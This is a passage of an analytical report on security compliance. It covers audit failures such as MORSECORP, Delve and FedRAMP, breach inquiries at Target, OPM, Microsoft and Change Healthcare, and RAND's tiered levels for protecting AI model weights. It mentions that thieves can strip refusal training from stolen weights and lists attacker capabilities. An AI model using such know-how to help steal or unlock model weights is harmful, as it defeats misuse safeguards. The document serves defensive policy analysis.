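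The sharp drop in 2023 is less reliable than this pattern. The percentages for all twelve main requirements match whole numbers of organisations out of 63, which suggests that the 14.3% represents nine organisations. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 25%. The 2022 figures similarly match 11 out of 34. Verizon attributes part of the drop to moving to a new version of the standard, so revising a list of controls may itself cause some of them to lapse.

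Verizon also profits from compliance work. Breat, one of its managers, wrote in *Beyond PCI* that it had completed 20,000 compliance assessments since 2012. Verizon sells both assessments and consulting, so it has an obvious interest in reporting that a yearly pass isn't enough. Still, it was frank about the limits of its own product in its 2015 edition, writing that an assessment proves only that a company could demonstrate compliance "at that moment" for the sample of systems the assessor checked, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions. In that edition, 80% of organisations had failed their interim assessment, down from 92.5% two years earlier.

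### A score of 104 that should have been −142

Defence contractors that have to follow SP 800-171 must implement all 110 of its requirements and report a score to the Defense Department. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it has not met:

score = 110 − 5a − 3b − c,

where a, b and c are the numbers of unmet requirements at each weight.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Likely effect of leaving one out | Most that a contractor can lose |
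|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Serious exploitation of the network or theft of data | 220 |
| 3 | 14 | A specific and confined effect on security | 42 |
| 1 | 51 | A limited or indirect effect | 51 |
| No score possible | 1 | No written security plan for an assessor to check against | – |
| Total | 110 | | 313 |

The lowest possible score is therefore 110 − 313 = −203. A contractor gets no credit for partly meeting a requirement, with two exceptions. It loses 3 points instead of 5 if it has two-factor login only for administrators and remote users, or if it encrypts data with a product the government has not validated. The weights make the score more informative than a simple count, since two contractors that each miss ten requirements could score 100 and 60.

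MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110 in January 2021, which meant it could have missed at most six requirements. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company had implemented only 22% of the requirements, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of the case, *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP Over Cybersecurity Program*. It therefore lost 252 points on about 86 unmet requirements, an average of 2.9 each. The average for the whole list is also 2.9, so the company had missed important requirements as well as minor ones.

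The company did not correct its score until June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's warning and three months after a federal subpoena. In March 2025 it admitted the facts above and settled under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

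A careful reader of MORSECORP's paperwork might have been suspicious much earlier. From January 2018 until 21 January 2021, the company had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems. Alston & Bird also give 21 January 2021 as the date it submitted the score. A company would have had trouble meeting nearly all the requirements for three years without writing down what its systems were.

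A whistleblower brought the case to light, sued on the government's behalf, and received $851,000 of the settlement. The consultant's assessment was not enough by itself, because the company did not have to tell anyone else about it. An AI company that assesses its own safeguards can similarly keep a bad result to itself, unless a rule requires it to report later assessments as well as the first.

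### The allegations against Delve

Outside assessors are supposed to prevent this, but their clients usually choose and pay them. In March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to work for a former customer of Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, accused the company of turning outside assessment into a formality (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The allegations mostly concern SOC 2 reports, in which a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Many businesses ask for one before they buy software.

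The central allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' test results and conclusions itself, and that accounting firms signed them without doing the work. The evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software. Among them were 259 "Type II" reports, which are supposed to cover how well controls worked over a period, in this case three months. All 259 stated that nobody could test certain controls because the company had not had a security incident, made a significant change to its key staff, or lost a customer.

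Somebody almost certainly copied these results from a template. If one company in a hundred changed its key staff in a given three months, the chance that none of 259 did would be 7% (0.99²⁵⁹). If one in ten did, the chance would be about one in 700 billion.

But the leaked reports were drafts. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues audit reports. It says Delve gives customers a draft to edit, and independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Customers may choose their own auditor. The response also says similar wording is normal because many companies adopt the same standard set of controls, and that Delve's ready-made board minutes and policies are only starting points.

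The reply is a reasonable explanation for identical controls. It is less persuasive about identical results, because a template has no need to state in advance that a company lost no customers. deepdelver also reported that some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its systems, though these verdicts could be placeholders that auditors later replaced. Settling the question would require comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' own notes.

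About two weeks later, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, was more apologetic in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. It had removed some audit firms from its network, stopped all automation that interacted with audits, and was offering every active customer a free new audit. Kaushik also blamed the posts on an attacker who had bought the product under false pretences, stolen data, and mixed fabricated claims with material taken out of context. Even if the documents were stolen, they could still be accurate. The offer of new audits is also hard to reconcile with Kaushik's earlier assurance to customers that the leak did not affect the validity of their reports, although a company might make the same offer just to calm its customers.

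Customers may suffer most if the allegations are true. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from a cybersecurity research firm, points out that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable for them. According to deepdelver, the price was a warning sign. Delve supposedly cut its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 while adding an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the full $6,000 went to the penetration test, that would be $30 an hour, with nothing left for the two audits. Deepdelver says the customer received only an automated scan.

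### How FedRAMP approved a system it could not assess

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of Office 365 services for sensitive government data, has a better documented history. In March 2026 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reconstructed the service's approval from internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

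Microsoft hired two accredited assessors in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that in 2020 both firms privately admitted it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such warnings in confidence, because it knew they might not want to include them in a report the client was paying for. This private channel revealed some problems, but it also meant that FedRAMP did not fully trust the official reports its system depended on.

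Kratos stands by its assessment, denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied every diagram the rules required. Microsoft says it knows of no private warnings. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, says the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams of where data is encrypted as it moves between servers, starting with the email service. After three years, 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still did not have them, and FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023. Microsoft says there was no standard for such diagrams, so it had to guess how much detail to include. The reviewers say Amazon and Google routinely provided them.

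A new team restarted the review in 2024. It finished reviewing only two of the many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024, with a cover report warning of unknown risks. Microsoft says it never received the team's criticism and has met the conditions of the authorization.

FedRAMP's reviewers approved Microsoft's GCC High despite their written doubts, largely because federal agencies were already using it. The reviewers did not work for Microsoft, so the assessors' fees can't explain the decision. The Justice Department had adopted the system in 2020, and the rules let other agencies do the same while the review continued. By 2024, a refusal would have disrupted every agency using it. In a December 2023 meeting, the Justice Department's chief information officer had sided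 with Microsoft against FedRAMP. An AI regulator would face the same pressure if it let companies release a model before its assessment was finished.

This shows only that the reviewers could not tell whether GCC High is secure, not that it is insecure. But agencies could easily misread the authorization as proof of security. The General Services Administration told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have the information to decide for themselves. According to ProPublica, many agencies don't have the staff to do so.

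A determined client may also deceive an assessor who asks the right questions. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture, who allegedly hid a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and told colleagues to conceal the platform's true state during demonstrations. The former employee has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself.

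### Inspectors who find the same failures every year

Federal agencies' own systems get more independent scrutiny. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, the 2014 successor to the 2002 statute, each agency's inspector general evaluates its security program every year, often through an outside audit firm. Inspectors general work inside the agency but do not report to the managers they evaluate. They rate programs on a five-level scale from "ad hoc" to "optimized", and a program normally has to reach the fourth level to count as effective.

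Inspectors rated the information security programs of 18 of 23 large federal agencies "not effective" in 2021, and 15 of 23 in 2022. FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation 'Mostly Ineffective'* reports these ratings in its summary of a government-wide review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The results of more recent audits of single agencies are not much better. SBA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)*, from the Small Business Administration's inspector general, found that the agency had defined policies but had not consistently implemented them. According to the news site FedScoop, the agency fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas but earned the top rating for responding to incidents.

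ExecutiveGov reported that auditors made 19 recommendations to the Department of Veterans Affairs, only two of which were new. The auditors traced several of the other 17 to deficiencies that had appeared in earlier audits. The department resolved six other recommendations but disagreed with the audit's conclusions about what it should do next.

These auditors had no reason to flatter the agencies and evidently reported honestly. But while the Gujarat regulator could close a factory, no one can shut down an agency that veterans depend on, and the official who authorises its systems can keep accepting the same weaknesses every year. Honest findings need some consequence, such as a deadline after which a senior official must personally approve each remaining weakness or switch the system off.

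The ratings also measure security imperfectly. Agencies and inspectors told the Government Accountability Office that some of the metrics were not useful. A program gets a poor rating for being immature by the government's definition, whether or not intruders have broken in.

### Longer lists and looser wording

Some of the inspectors' complaints may reflect how much the agencies have to do. By Ren's count, SP 800-53 grew by 83% between 2005 and 2020, not counting enhancements. NIST had good reasons for many of the additions, such as threats from suppliers that few people worried about in 2005. The baselines also don't require agencies to implement every control.

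Even so, every added control takes time to check. Suppose an assessor has 400 hours for one system. That allows 161 minutes for each of the 149 entries in the low baseline, but only 65 minutes for each of the 370 in the high baseline. The most important systems would then get the most superficial checks, unless the agency more than doubled the assessor's hours. If 4.5% of entries had lapsed at any given time, as in the card industry, a high system would have about 17 failures for an official to explain or accept, compared with about 7 for a low one. Officials who routinely accept that many failures may overlook a serious one.

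NIST's 2024 revision of SP 800-171 has 97 requirements instead of 110, but this does not necessarily mean less work. The number fell partly because NIST merged some requirements, and a merged requirement can take just as long to check as the separate ones it replaced.

The blanks that NIST leaves for organisations to fill in also loosen the wording. Under AC-2, an organisation could choose to review its accounts every month or every five years, and an assessor who checks only whether it follows its own policy would pass either one. Most of the control's strength therefore depends on a number that isn't in the catalog. Some schemes set that number centrally. Where they don't, an organisation can weaken its protection considerably without any change to the published control, so an outsider has to compare the numbers in its security plans from year to year. AI companies can loosen their requirements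 more directly, since they write and revise their own frameworks.

### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP is now replacing much of its old process, in which a cloud company described how it met a long list of SP 800-53 controls. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a field report by a participant in the FedRAMP 20x pilot that began in 2025, explains that a company now demonstrates a set of "Key Security Indicators" with automated, machine-readable evidence and keeps reporting after it is approved.

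For example, under the old process, a company might state in writing that all staff use two-factor login, and an assessor would check a sample of accounts once a year. Under the new process, a program could check every account daily and publish how many lack a second factor. If a control fails at a random time, a yearly check finds the failure after six months on average, and a daily check after half a day. Automation is therefore a very good remedy for lapses, at least in controls that a program can observe.

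Automated checking is a weaker remedy for inflated scores, because the company usually writes the program that does the checking. A query that leaves out contractors' accounts can report perfect compliance every day, even if those accounts break the rules. FedRAMP seems aware of this. In its recap of the pilot's second phase, FedRAMP (2026) wrote that reviews went much faster when assessors had examined the code behind the checks and the company had clearly defined what counted as a failure. Programs also can't check a server that is missing from the company's inventory, and inventories were among the weakest points in Verizon's data.

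The new process still leaves assessors dependent on their clients, and it makes their job less well defined. Assessors in the second phase liked working closely with the companies but were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover. Without a fixed list to show when the work is finished, an assessor who wants to please a client can stop early and justify it as professional judgment.

The approach also moves further from fixed requirements, and FedRAMP has extended it in a new rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* explains that the rules largely expect cloud companies to define and justify their own security methods. AI companies' frameworks already work in much the same way and have the same weakness. If FedRAMP's staff can't judge a company's justifications, the company has effectively set its own standard. ProPublica reported that budget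 cuts had left FedRAMP with about two dozen employees, who were under pressure to approve services at a record pace.

The pilots showed that the process is workable. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete submissions in the first phase, of which FedRAMP was able to review 13. The second phase, at the moderate level, had 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP authorized a first group in March 2026 and six more companies by late April. It praised the approach for freeing security teams from "checkbox compliance and performative security". But FedRAMP was evaluating its own program, mostly on speed, ease of use and participants' satisfaction. The real test would be to compare the number of break-ins or serious weaknesses with those under the old process, which FedRAMP did not do.

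FedRAMP is going ahead without that test. The new rules set "a defined end date" for new submissions under the old process, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). The trade publication MeriTalk gives that date as 11 June 2027, and the rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027. AI regulators should soon be able to learn from the results if someone collects data on incidents under both processes before the old one ends.

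### Warning signs in an audit file

An outsider who can read an audit file but can't test the system can look for the following signs. Each can have an innocent explanation, so they are reasons to ask for more evidence rather than proof of fraud.

- Evidence bunches up just before the annual assessment. If a company is supposed to review its logs every week, the file should contain reviews from ordinary weeks in the middle of the year.
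- The company's first security plan has the same date as an almost perfect score.
- The auditor's conclusions are older than the evidence, or the same results, including the same grammatical mistakes, appear in reports on unrelated companies.
- Controls went untested because nothing triggered them, even though the trigger is something as common as an employee changing jobs.
- The fee divided by the promised hours is less than any competent tester would accept.
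- The certificate covers a whole product, but the assessor examined only a few of its parts.
- Old findings return each year with new deadlines.
- The intervals that the company chose for itself, such as the time between account reviews, get longer from one plan to the next.
- An automated check has never failed, and nobody can say which accounts or machines it leaves out.

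## Investigations of breaches at certified organisations

Organisations that pass security audits can still be breached. In 2017 intruders exposed the financial profiles that the credit bureau Equifax held on more than 145 million people. Stiles (2018), in *Information Security Trust and Outcomes*, notes that Equifax was then advertising a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate and a federal authorisation on its website, and kept doing so while it investigated the attack.

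A certified organisation can be breached because the baseline lacks the control that would have stopped the attack, because the organisation does not have a required control working, or because the attackers overcome a control that works as intended. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Official inquiries into four large breaches contain enough detail to attempt to classify them by cause, although one of the victims was a federal agency that had let many of its authorisations lapse.

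### Target, 2013

An assessor certified the American retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013. Attackers entered its network on 12 November, and by mid-December they had taken 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff reconstructed the attack from press reports and expert analyses in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), before Target had finished its own forensic examination.

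The attackers started with Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor with remote access to Target's network for billing. They apparently infected Fazio's computers by email and stole its password. They then moved from the billing system to the cash registers, where they installed software that copied card data as customers paid. The basic version of this software sold for around $2,000 on criminal forums. The Senate staff could not establish how the attackers got from billing to the registers, but concluded that Target had probably failed to isolate the most sensitive parts of its network.

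A second login factor might have made Fazio's password useless. PCI DSS required a second factor for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system was not technically part of one. A former manager said that Target rarely asked small contractors for a second factor.

Target also had a later chance to stop the theft. Its detection software reportedly raised an urgent alert on 30 November, two days before any card data left the network, and more alerts followed. The security team did not act on them, and it had not allowed the software to delete malware automatically. Staff may have taken the alerts for false alarms. Target learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December. PCI DSS required the company to monitor critical system files for tampering, but such monitoring does little good if nobody responds to what it finds.

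### The Office of Personnel Management, 2015

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human resources agency. Intruders took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees and background-check data on 21.5 million people, according to the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). OPM discovered one intruder in March 2014 and another in April 2015. In a memo, the committee's Democratic staff attributed the breach partly to OPM contractors' stolen login details, according to Nextgov's *Chaffetz details where OPM went wrong, warns about future* (2016).

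OPM was supposed to follow the federal procedure of baselines, assessments and authorisation, but had fallen behind. Esser (2015), of the agency's inspector general's office, told Congress that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation in the 2014 fiscal year were running without a valid one. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2015) found that up to 23 major systems lacked a valid authorisation a year later. In April 2015, the month OPM found the second intruder, its chief information officer issued a memo extending every authorisation that had expired, according to a passage from the audit on the website beSpacific.

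The inspector general later acknowledged, in a report that FedScoop's *Audit* quotes, that a system without a valid authorisation is not necessarily insecure, but is much more likely to have unidentified weaknesses.

The missing second login factor is a more direct explanation. OPM introduced one for remote logins in early 2015. The government had long required this measure of agencies, and the House committee's majority staff concluded that it "would have precluded continued access by the intruder" (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2016). According to Nextgov, OPM had required only 1% of users to log in with an identity card. SecurityWeek reports that after the first intrusion, OPM's director of security operations recommended a detection product that later proved good at finding threats, but the agency's leaders did not deploy it until they had found the second intruder.

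### Microsoft Exchange Online, 2023

In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and industry experts, interviewed 20 organisations for its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

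When someone logs in to such a service, the provider issues a token, a digitally signed file that lets the user back in without a password. Anyone who has the signing key can forge tokens. The group had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and a flaw in Microsoft's software meant that tokens signed with it also worked on business and government accounts. The group could therefore open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

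Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped replacing them that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic warning for keys that were too old. The board found that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys.

FedRAMP covers Exchange Online, but the board found that the government's compliance rules did not consistently require good practice in managing keys or issuing tokens. NIST's catalog has a control for cryptographic keys, SC-12, which applies at all three tiers. Like AC-2, it leaves the details to the organisation, so an organisation could in principle comply while a key stayed valid for seven years.

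The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security team had written a custom alert that used detailed access logs, which Microsoft provided at the time only to customers who paid for a premium licence. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity that set it off could have been normal, but the team investigated it, unlike Target's security team.

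### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare, which UnitedHealth Group bought in late 2022, passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a portal that staff used for remote desktop access. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told senators that the portal did not have multi-factor authentication (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024). The attackers moved through the network and copied health data between 17 and 20 February. On 21 February they launched ransomware that encrypted the company's systems and disrupted payments across the country, and UnitedHealth paid a ransom.

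Change Healthcare's *Accreditations & Certifications* lists a SOC 2 report, PCI DSS certification for four payment products, and certification under HITRUST, a health-care scheme that combines requirements from several other standards. The SOC 2 and HITRUST entries both list the company's "enterprise infrastructure" as in scope.

UnitedHealth Group's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty* explain that company policy required multifactor authentication on externally accessible applications. The portal ran on an old Change Healthcare server that staff were still bringing up to UnitedHealth's standards more than a year after the purchase. MPR News' *Change Healthcare cyberattack was due to a lack of multifactor authentication* (2024) reports that Witty said the company was still trying to understand why the server lacked this protection.

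Senators also asked whether the HITRUST audits had identified the gap. UnitedHealth described the HITRUST framework in reply and stated that the certificates covered "certain" of Change Healthcare's systems. In October 2024 Wyden (2024), who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, was still asking whether any auditor had ever reviewed the server. The answer would help to identify the remedy, because more careful auditing could have found the gap only if the server was within the audits' scope.

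### Sorting the failures

For each case, the table lists the control that seems most likely to have stopped the attack or greatly reduced the damage. Target has two rows because its two missed opportunities belong in different classes.

| Breach | Certificate or authorisation | Control that would have mattered | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 2013 | PCI DSS | Second login factor for contractors using the billing system | Absent from the baseline, which required it only for payment networks |
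| Target, 2013 | PCI DSS | Monitoring that staff act on | Required but not operating |
| OPM, 2015 | Federal authorisation, lapsed for many systems | Second login factor for remote access | Required but not operating |
| Microsoft, 2023 | FedRAMP | Regular replacement of signing keys | Absent from the baseline, or left to the company |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | HITRUST, SOC 2 and others | Second login factor on the remote portal | Required by company policy but not operating |

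The classes depend partly on which document one treats as the baseline. Microsoft had planned to retire the old key, so by its own standards the control was required but not operating.

No row shows attackers overcoming a control that was working properly. The original theft of Microsoft's key might be an exception, because Microsoft kept its signing systems separate from its office network and the thieves were skilled. But the Cyber Safety Review Board judged that Microsoft had not protected the key well enough, and Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations without establishing how the thieves got it.

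### A better catalog, better checks or a higher tier

When a control is missing from the baseline, someone needs to improve the catalog. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked NIST to add protections for cloud login systems to SP 800-53 and to keep adding and removing baseline controls as threats change. The board did not prescribe one design, because Amazon, Google and Oracle had each solved the problem differently. Google, for example, records the tokens it issues where possible, so it can reject forged ones. A catalog entry could require providers to reject tokens they did not issue and set a maximum age for keys, without dictating the design. The board gives monthly key replacement as an example. At that rate, a key stolen in 2021, when Microsoft suspects the theft happened, would have been useless long before the 2023 breach.

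PCI DSS already had the requirement that would have closed Target's gap, but it did not apply to the system where the attackers started, so the remedy is to widen the standard's scope rather than add a new control. AI companies could easily repeat this mistake by imposing strict rules on the servers that store a model's weights but weak ones on a contractor's account that connects to the same network.

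Adding more controls will not help when a required control is not operating. NIST's current catalog requires a second login factor even in the low tier, so an organisation that has failed to install one has a gap that 83 more requirements will not fix. It needs someone to find the gap and someone with the power to force a fix. OPM's inspector general had been warning the agency for years, so the bigger problem there was that its leaders could ignore the findings.

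Assessors also need to look at how failures combine. Stiles followed one company through several years of federal compliance assessments and compared them with other evidence, such as penetration tests. The formal assessment gave too much weight to isolated controls and did not highlight broader risks. A more realistic check would be to give testers a contractor's stolen password and see how far they get. This would have been a good test of Target, OPM and Change Healthcare, where attackers used stolen login details.

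Newly acquired companies need particular attention. Change Healthcare's server came with an acquisition. In 2021, Microsoft gave corporate network access to an engineer from Affirmed Networks, a firm it had bought in 2020, whose computer the hacking group had already compromised. Microsoft suspects that this led to the theft of the key, although it has no specific evidence. A baseline could require a company to inspect an acquired firm's machines before connecting them, and set a deadline for bringing the firm's other systems up to standard.

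If attackers overcome a working control, the organisation may need the stronger controls of a higher tier, or a design that limits what one successful attack gains. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended separate signing keys for different customers, so that a thief with one key could read one customer's mail instead of nearly everyone's. This approach does little for model weights, which a thief gets whole, but it suits AI agents, since a company can limit each one to a few files and tools.

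### What inquiries can and cannot establish

Inquiries cover only attacks that succeeded. Witty told senators that UnitedHealth blocks more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year. That is the company's own figure, and most of the attempts were probably crude, but nobody writes a public report on any of them. If a control stopped 99% of 1,000 serious attacks, investigators would study only the ten that succeeded and find that the control had failed every time.

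For the same reason, the missing second login factor in three of these four cases is weaker evidence than it looks. If three-quarters of comparable organisations had a similar gap, about three breaches in four would involve it even if the control made no difference. If only a quarter had the gap, the same share of breaches would mean that organisations with it were nine times as likely to be breached as those without it (3 ÷ ⅓). The inquiries did not measure how common the gap was among organisations that were not breached. There are good technical reasons to want a second login factor, but four famous breaches can't establish how much it helps.

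The lack of clear cases in which attackers overcame a working control may also be misleading. Attackers who can do so may also be able to avoid discovery, and an undiscovered breach is not investigated. The State Department noticed the 2023 intrusion partly because it had paid for better logs. Congress may be more inclined to investigate embarrassing failures than sophisticated attacks on well-run organisations.

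Choosing one decisive control for the table is a matter of judgment made in hindsight. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff used a "kill chain", a model in which an attacker has to complete a series of steps and the defender needs to stop only one, so every missed chance looks decisive. The Cyber Safety Review Board listed eight measures, each of which would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the Microsoft intrusion. Attackers also adapt. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, the group almost immediately began sending phishing emails to regain access to the same accounts.

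Experts looking at the same evidence can disagree about how hard an attack was to stop. A director at the security firm McAfee called the Target malware "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while a Homeland Security official described it to Congress as "incredibly sophisticated". Politics can also influence the findings. The House committee's Republican majority conducted the OPM inquiry, and the Democratic staff complained that it neglected the role of contractors.

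Investigators also depend on evidence that the victim controls. Before the House Oversight Committee issued a subpoena in February 2016, OPM had not fully answered any of its information requests on time. OPM also returned a security firm's device with the contents erased, despite an order to preserve evidence. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation for the theft of its key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for part of the explanation, but took six months to correct it.

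Better records would at least make the next inquiry more informative. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their signing keys and keep the logs while a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. An AI baseline could require the same for access to model weights.

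## Model-weight security already written as tiered controls

Protecting model weights is the part of frontier AI safety closest to ordinary information security, and specialists have already written tiers and control lists for it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five levels of protection. In March 2026, another group turned part of the highest level into an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalog, and NIST has been working on its own overlays.

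### Why theft defeats the other safeguards

Producing model weights costs far more than using them. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would also need to know the model's architecture (its structure before training), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

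A stolen copy of a model runs without the developer's filters and account bans. Refusal training comes with the weights, but a thief can remove it, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights.

Measures against misuse depend on weight security. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were saying that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. To prevent that, the companies had to stop extremists from getting dangerous answers through the normal service and from stealing the weights.

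Weight theft is also permanent, because nobody can recall copied weights the way Microsoft could cancel its stolen signing key. RAND cites news reports of leaked models from Meta and Mistral, and considers at least one of them to have been among the best available at the time.

### RAND's five attackers and five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and with their help sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the attackers' resources and skills. Each security level is the protection needed against the class with the same number, and includes all the measures from the levels below it.

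| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Multifactor login; access logs; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; SP 800-171; two independent layers of security |
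| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; FedRAMP High; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

To decide which measures belonged at which level, RAND listed 38 ways an attacker could advance towards the weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and armed break-ins. The experts then estimated how feasible each one was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Defences against an attack went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1:

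level = the smallest k for which the score of OCk is greater than 1.

Suppose an attack scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for attacker classes OC1 to OC5. A company would need a defence against it at SL4 and SL5 but not at SL3. RAND found eight attacks that were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, and suggested that many companies might not be considering them.

RAND started with this rule, then adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation, partly so that each level would have backup defences if one failed. The scores are rough summaries of opinion rather than averages, and most experts commented on a minority of the attacks.

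The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, so the upper levels are informed guesses. Better evidence would be hard to get, since national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

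A claim to be "at SL3" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a company has the listed measures, which an assessor can check, or that it would probably stop an attack by a cybercrime syndicate, as RAND's definition requires. RAND did not test whether the measures would stop such an attack, and it describes its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

### Tiers by attacker and tiers by impact

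Federal tiers are based on the damage a breach would do, regardless of who might attempt it. RAND's levels specify the attacker but do not determine which models need which level. A company therefore has to test what a model can do, decide who might go to great lengths to steal it, and choose the level that would stop them.

The federal baselines leave defenses against insiders and advanced attackers to tailoring. Asking about the attacker corrects this weakness. RAND treats compliance with FedRAMP High as one of many measures in SL4, so a company that implemented only the federal high baseline would fall well short of that level.

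Attacker-based levels can also be tested in principle, because a company can hire people to play the attacker. Commercial testers may not be good enough for the top levels. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, proposes that the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly attacks on strategically important AI systems, using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and insiders' passwords.

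The main drawback is that attackers improve, while RAND's scores describe what each class of attacker could do in 2024. In May 2025, Thiergart reported that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. If AI gives criminal gangs abilities that only intelligence agencies used to have, the SL3 list as written will no longer protect against OC3 attackers. The only remedy for this kind of checklist drift is to keep rescoring the attacks.

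The definitions also concern single operations. Suppose an SL4 system has a 95% chance of defeating any one state operation and faces ten independent operations. The chance that it defeats all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Only one operation has to succeed for the weights to be stolen, so the chance of theft is about 40%.

### The SL5 overlay

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is version 0.1 of a standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with security staff from AI companies, data centers and government. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker comparable to 1,000 highly skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, so this first version concentrates on things that take years to arrange,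 such as secure buildings, specialised chips and staff vetting.

The SL5 controls are written as an overlay on SP 800-53 for three reasons. High-security organisations already use and trust the catalog. Organisations that have implemented its controls can adopt an overlay easily. The format also highlights what is new for SL5 without restating everything else.

The draft covers 43 controls in 10 families. For each control, Thiergart and colleagues reprint NIST's text, add guidance and in many cases fill in the blanks. About half of the 43 are already in the federal high baseline, and nearly all the others were in the catalog but not assigned to any tier. The catalog had no direct equivalent for the strict building rules, so the draft takes those from the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that hold classified material.

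Under the draft, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas inside a larger network with no outside connections. Three controls show how much the overlay adds to NIST's wording.

**SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration".** NIST requires an organisation to prevent data from leaving without permission and to test this at intervals of its choice. The overlay specifies a method, which is hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Even if nobody notices a theft, it should take too long to be worthwhile:

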